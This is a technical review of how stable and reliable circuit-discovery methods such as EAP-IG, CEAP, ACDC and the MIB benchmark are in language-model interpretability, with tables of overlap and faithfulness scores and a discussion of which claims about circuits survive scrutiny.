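Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits from EAP-IG change with the data. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, on subject-verb agreement and on Greater-Than, where the model has to complete a year later than one in the prompt. They resampled each set of prompts 100 times, and also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. These are the average Jaccard indices for the five combinations that they tested in all three ways:

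| Model and task | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Two circuits of 20 edges with an index of 0.67 share 16 edges, so the circuits in GPT-2 small are fairly similar. The low figures for Llama are harder to interpret. On IOI, the circuits from resampled prompts gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of prompts, so their low overlap is not evidence that the model has many working circuits.

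The gap between the first two columns is also odd, because resampling a dataset should change the results about as much as drawing a fresh one of the same size. Yet on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from new datasets disagreed with the model on only 15 per cent of prompts. The experiments probably differed in something else, such as the prompts or the size of the circuits. This comparison can't establish Méloux and colleagues' inference that the general mechanism is more robust to rephrasing than to sampling noise.

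They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Only one of their own eight combinations of model and task passes: subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuit has a single edge and the overlap is 1.00.

### Errors in the scores

Part of the variation comes from the prompts, because an edge's effect differs between prompts even when it is measured exactly. Méloux and colleagues ran exact patches on every edge of GPT-2 small for IOI and Greater-Than, and the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP scores, which estimate these effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the gradient estimate adds error of its own.

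An average can be reliable even when the values vary widely between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error of an average over 100 prompts is 10 per cent of the mean. Suppose the averages in the four-edge example are the true ones and the errors are independent. With 100 prompts, A would almost never fall below B, but B would rank above C only 57 per cent of the time. With 10,000 prompts, this rises to 96 per cent. The edges close to the cut-off are therefore the unstable ones. More data makes them more stable, but it cannot correct a systematic error in the gradient, such as the one that saturation causes.

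Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, try to improve the scores themselves. Where EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the total change in an activation, their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a} \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

Here $x^0, \dots, x^K$ are evenly spaced blends of the two prompts and $a^k$ is the activation at $x^k$. As $K$ grows, the sum approaches a quantity called conductance.

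In the earlier example, where $e$ goes from 1 to 0, $a = e^2$ and the metric is $a^2$, EAP-IG gave −⅔, while conductance gives the true effect, −1. EAP-IG's error can change how components are ranked. If a second component passes $e$ on unchanged and contributes $0.8e$ to the metric, its effect is −0.8. EAP-IG scores this component correctly and therefore ranks it above the first, even though the first has the larger effect. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks components by their effects when the metric is a sum of separate contributions. When components interact, as in the product $a_1 a_2$, conductance splits the change between them and differs from activation patching.

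Conductance is also complete for any set of edges that together determine the output. The proof of the random-guessing theorem therefore applies to conductance, as it does to activation patching, for questions about small changes to an activation.

To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits. They used two GPT-2 and two Pythia models and kept sentence templates separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful to the full model's metric. Some of EAP-IG's instability therefore comes from how it scores edges, though four samples per task give only a rough estimate of how much.

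### Prompts that use different edges

Wu and colleagues also computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the groups. Circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M and for other tasks.

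This seems to contradict the overlap of about 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. But they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and datasets with a similar mix of templates can give similar averages even if no single prompt uses the resulting circuit. They also did not paraphrase the subject-verb task.

The templates for that task may call for different computations. In "The authors that the teacher", the next verb agrees with the last word, "teacher". In "The book on the table", it agrees with the earlier noun "book", so an attention head has to carry that noun's number forward. Both are subject-verb agreement, but a model could use different edges for them.

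Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. Low overlap between circuits is not enough to support this conclusion, since different edges may do the same job. But they do report one case where the function differed. A circuit found on one prompt was supposed to promote plural verbs, but patching it on another prompt promoted singular ones.

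They also examined models trained to have few non-zero weights, which might be expected to use one compact circuit per task. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may therefore have been reusing the same few edges for everything.

Variation in how well a circuit does on single prompts is weaker evidence of different circuits. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as

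$$U = \left| 1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}} \right|$$

where $Q$ is the change in the metric between the corrupted and the clean prompt. On one prompt, $U$ was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 with a larger circuit. Extreme values usually came from a small denominator. If the model's metric changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, $U$ is 20 although the two differ by only 0.20. If the changes are 0.80 and 0.50, $U$ is only 0.375 although the difference is larger.

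Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares the scores of all edges, which avoids having to choose a circuit size. He divided addition problems for Gemma-2-2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. He then computed rank correlations between the subtasks' scores for the model's roughly 79,000 edges. With a threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five clusters, such as problems with equally long numbers and problems where the first number is longer. Accuracy also differed between clusters, and exchanging the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed it by more than 20 percentage points.

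Sun takes this as a sign that the model does not use a single addition procedure that treats both numbers alike. The accuracy gap supports that conclusion independently of the circuits. However, the differences in accuracy could also cause the differences between circuits, because patching may affect the metric differently on problems that the model gets wrong. The approach also still depends on an arbitrary threshold, since the 64 subtasks form one cluster at 0.4 and 64 clusters as the threshold approaches 1. Finally, a rank correlation gives the order of thousands of negligible edges as much weight as the order of the important ones.

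### Several routes to the same output

Redundancy can make circuits differ even when the scores are exact and the prompts identical. In the earlier function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, either input alone is enough to produce the output. ACDC tests edges in turn and removes those that make little difference, so it removes the edge from whichever input it tests first and must then keep the other. The two possible circuits share no edge, yet both reproduce the output. A method that patches each edge separately gives both edges a score of zero, so it may leave both out.

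Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the correct output was "D". The researchers kept this task fixed and varied the tokens across five conditions. Four conditions each used tokens from one frequency band, from rare to common in the training data, and the fifth sampled tokens in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted 75 circuits.

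The circuits were less specialised than their differences suggested. Their edges varied between bands, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger, but edges that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands supported the same conclusion. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different edges, so differences between bands cannot fully explain the disagreement.

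A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests correctly found different circuits with different functions. On the copying task, the transfer test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, but could have missed smaller ones. The researchers did not test for specialisation among token positions or among features inside a component.

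These findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, because rare and common tokens need the same copying operation, whereas a new sentence template may require information to move between different words. Running each template's circuit on the other templates, as Makou and colleagues did with frequency bands, would show how many of the differences between the templates' circuits are functional.

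Even an exhaustive search can find several circuits that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tested every subnetwork and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data by themselves.

The researchers also looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when only one is true and 2 when both are. Its activations are consistent with computing OR, if any value above 0.5 counts as "true", and with computing AND, if only values above 1.5 do.

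The figure of 85 overstates the number of mechanisms, because two circuits count as different even if the only difference is an extra edge that does nothing. In a second, more demanding test, the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps even under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches that they could not reduce further, including some for each algorithm. These explanations fit equally well, like the models in a Rashomon set, but they all describe one trained network.

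As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These networks are still tiny compared with a language model, whose circuits nobody can fully enumerate. Non-identifiability differs from the sampling instability in the four-edge example because more data would not help to choose among explanations that already pass every test.

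### Choices of method and size

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare discovery methods without fixing one circuit size. They measure faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between two answers' raw scores, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. They compute $f$ for circuits $C_k$ that contain up to a share $k$ of the edges, from 0.1 per cent upwards, and combine the results into two scores:

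$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk$$

A low CMD means the circuits behave like the model, and a high CPR means they favour the correct answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) added results from later submissions. Some of the CMD scores are below, including those for a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects.

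| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
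| EAP-IG with improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | not run |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average, but the CMD margin is small. Across all 11 model-task pairs, the method's mean CMD is 0.068, compared with 0.075 for EAP and 0.095 for the version of EAP-IG that blends activations.

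Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts because it is slow, so sampling noise may be one reason. Another may be that patching one edge at a time misses interactions between edges. Exact patching also did badly on a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. It ranked a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it only 28 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for EAP-IG with blended activations.

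The "improved edge selection" in the table, from one of the teams in the shared task, addresses the instability by resampling the training prompts and discarding edges whose average score changes sign. It also reserves a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges and selects the rest by solving an optimisation problem. Arad and colleagues suggest that the method may suppress edges with strong but inconsistent effects. The method did well on most tasks, but it did much worse than plain EAP on multiple choice in Llama, which had only 110 training prompts.

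CMD and CPR do not measure whether two methods find the same edges, so two methods can get the same score while sharing almost none. The two versions of EAP-IG both score 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small. On the same model and task, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit of 20 edges by blending inputs and one of 5 edges by blending activations, and the two had only one edge in common. The larger circuit disagreed with the model on 11 per cent of prompts and the smaller on 10 per cent. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if the larger circuit had contained all five edges of the smaller one, the Jaccard index would have been only 0.25.

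The rule for selecting edges can matter as much as the scores. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG with blended inputs has a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 3.20. CMD can never be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, so the two results must come from different selections of edges. A CPR of 3.20 means that the circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the model does, so a high CPR does not show that a circuit closely matches the model.

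Changing the replacement value can also change the circuit. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the word embeddings, and the selected edges changed with the amount of noise. As with the choice of baseline, such a change need not be an error.

### Claims that survive

Circuits that disagree about individual edges can still draw them from the same small part of the model. Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small while varying the data and settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Two random circuits of 20 edges would share about 0.01 edges on average, so the scores clearly contain information. Four edges appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits, according to the paper's list of frequencies (seven according to a caption). They include the connections to the output from the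 MLP in layer 10 and from one attention head in layer 9.

The claim that these two components write directly to the output on this task therefore holds under most of the settings tried. About half of the 464 edges appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits, so a claim that depends on one of them needs separate evidence. Even edges that appear consistently could be wrong, because the searches used closely related gradient methods, which could repeat the same systematic error every time.

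Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. They also show that claims about components and claims about edges need different tests. Many studies evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component, including edges that the search rejected. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A good result with all outgoing edges kept supports the claim that the selected components are sufficient, but not the claim that the selected edges are.

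Claims about components are also less precise than claims about edges. In MIB, node attribution patching, which selects whole components, had a CMD of 0.29 to 0.38 on IOI, compared with 0.01 to 0.15 for EAP. Selecting a component adds all its outgoing edges, so a circuit of a given size can contain fewer components.

Even thorough testing of a circuit shows only that its edges are sufficient on the tested prompts when the activations on all other edges are replaced in a particular way. The model may still have other paths to the same output. A researcher who removes a circuit to disable a behaviour therefore has to check that the behaviour is gone, using prompt templates that were not used to find the circuit.
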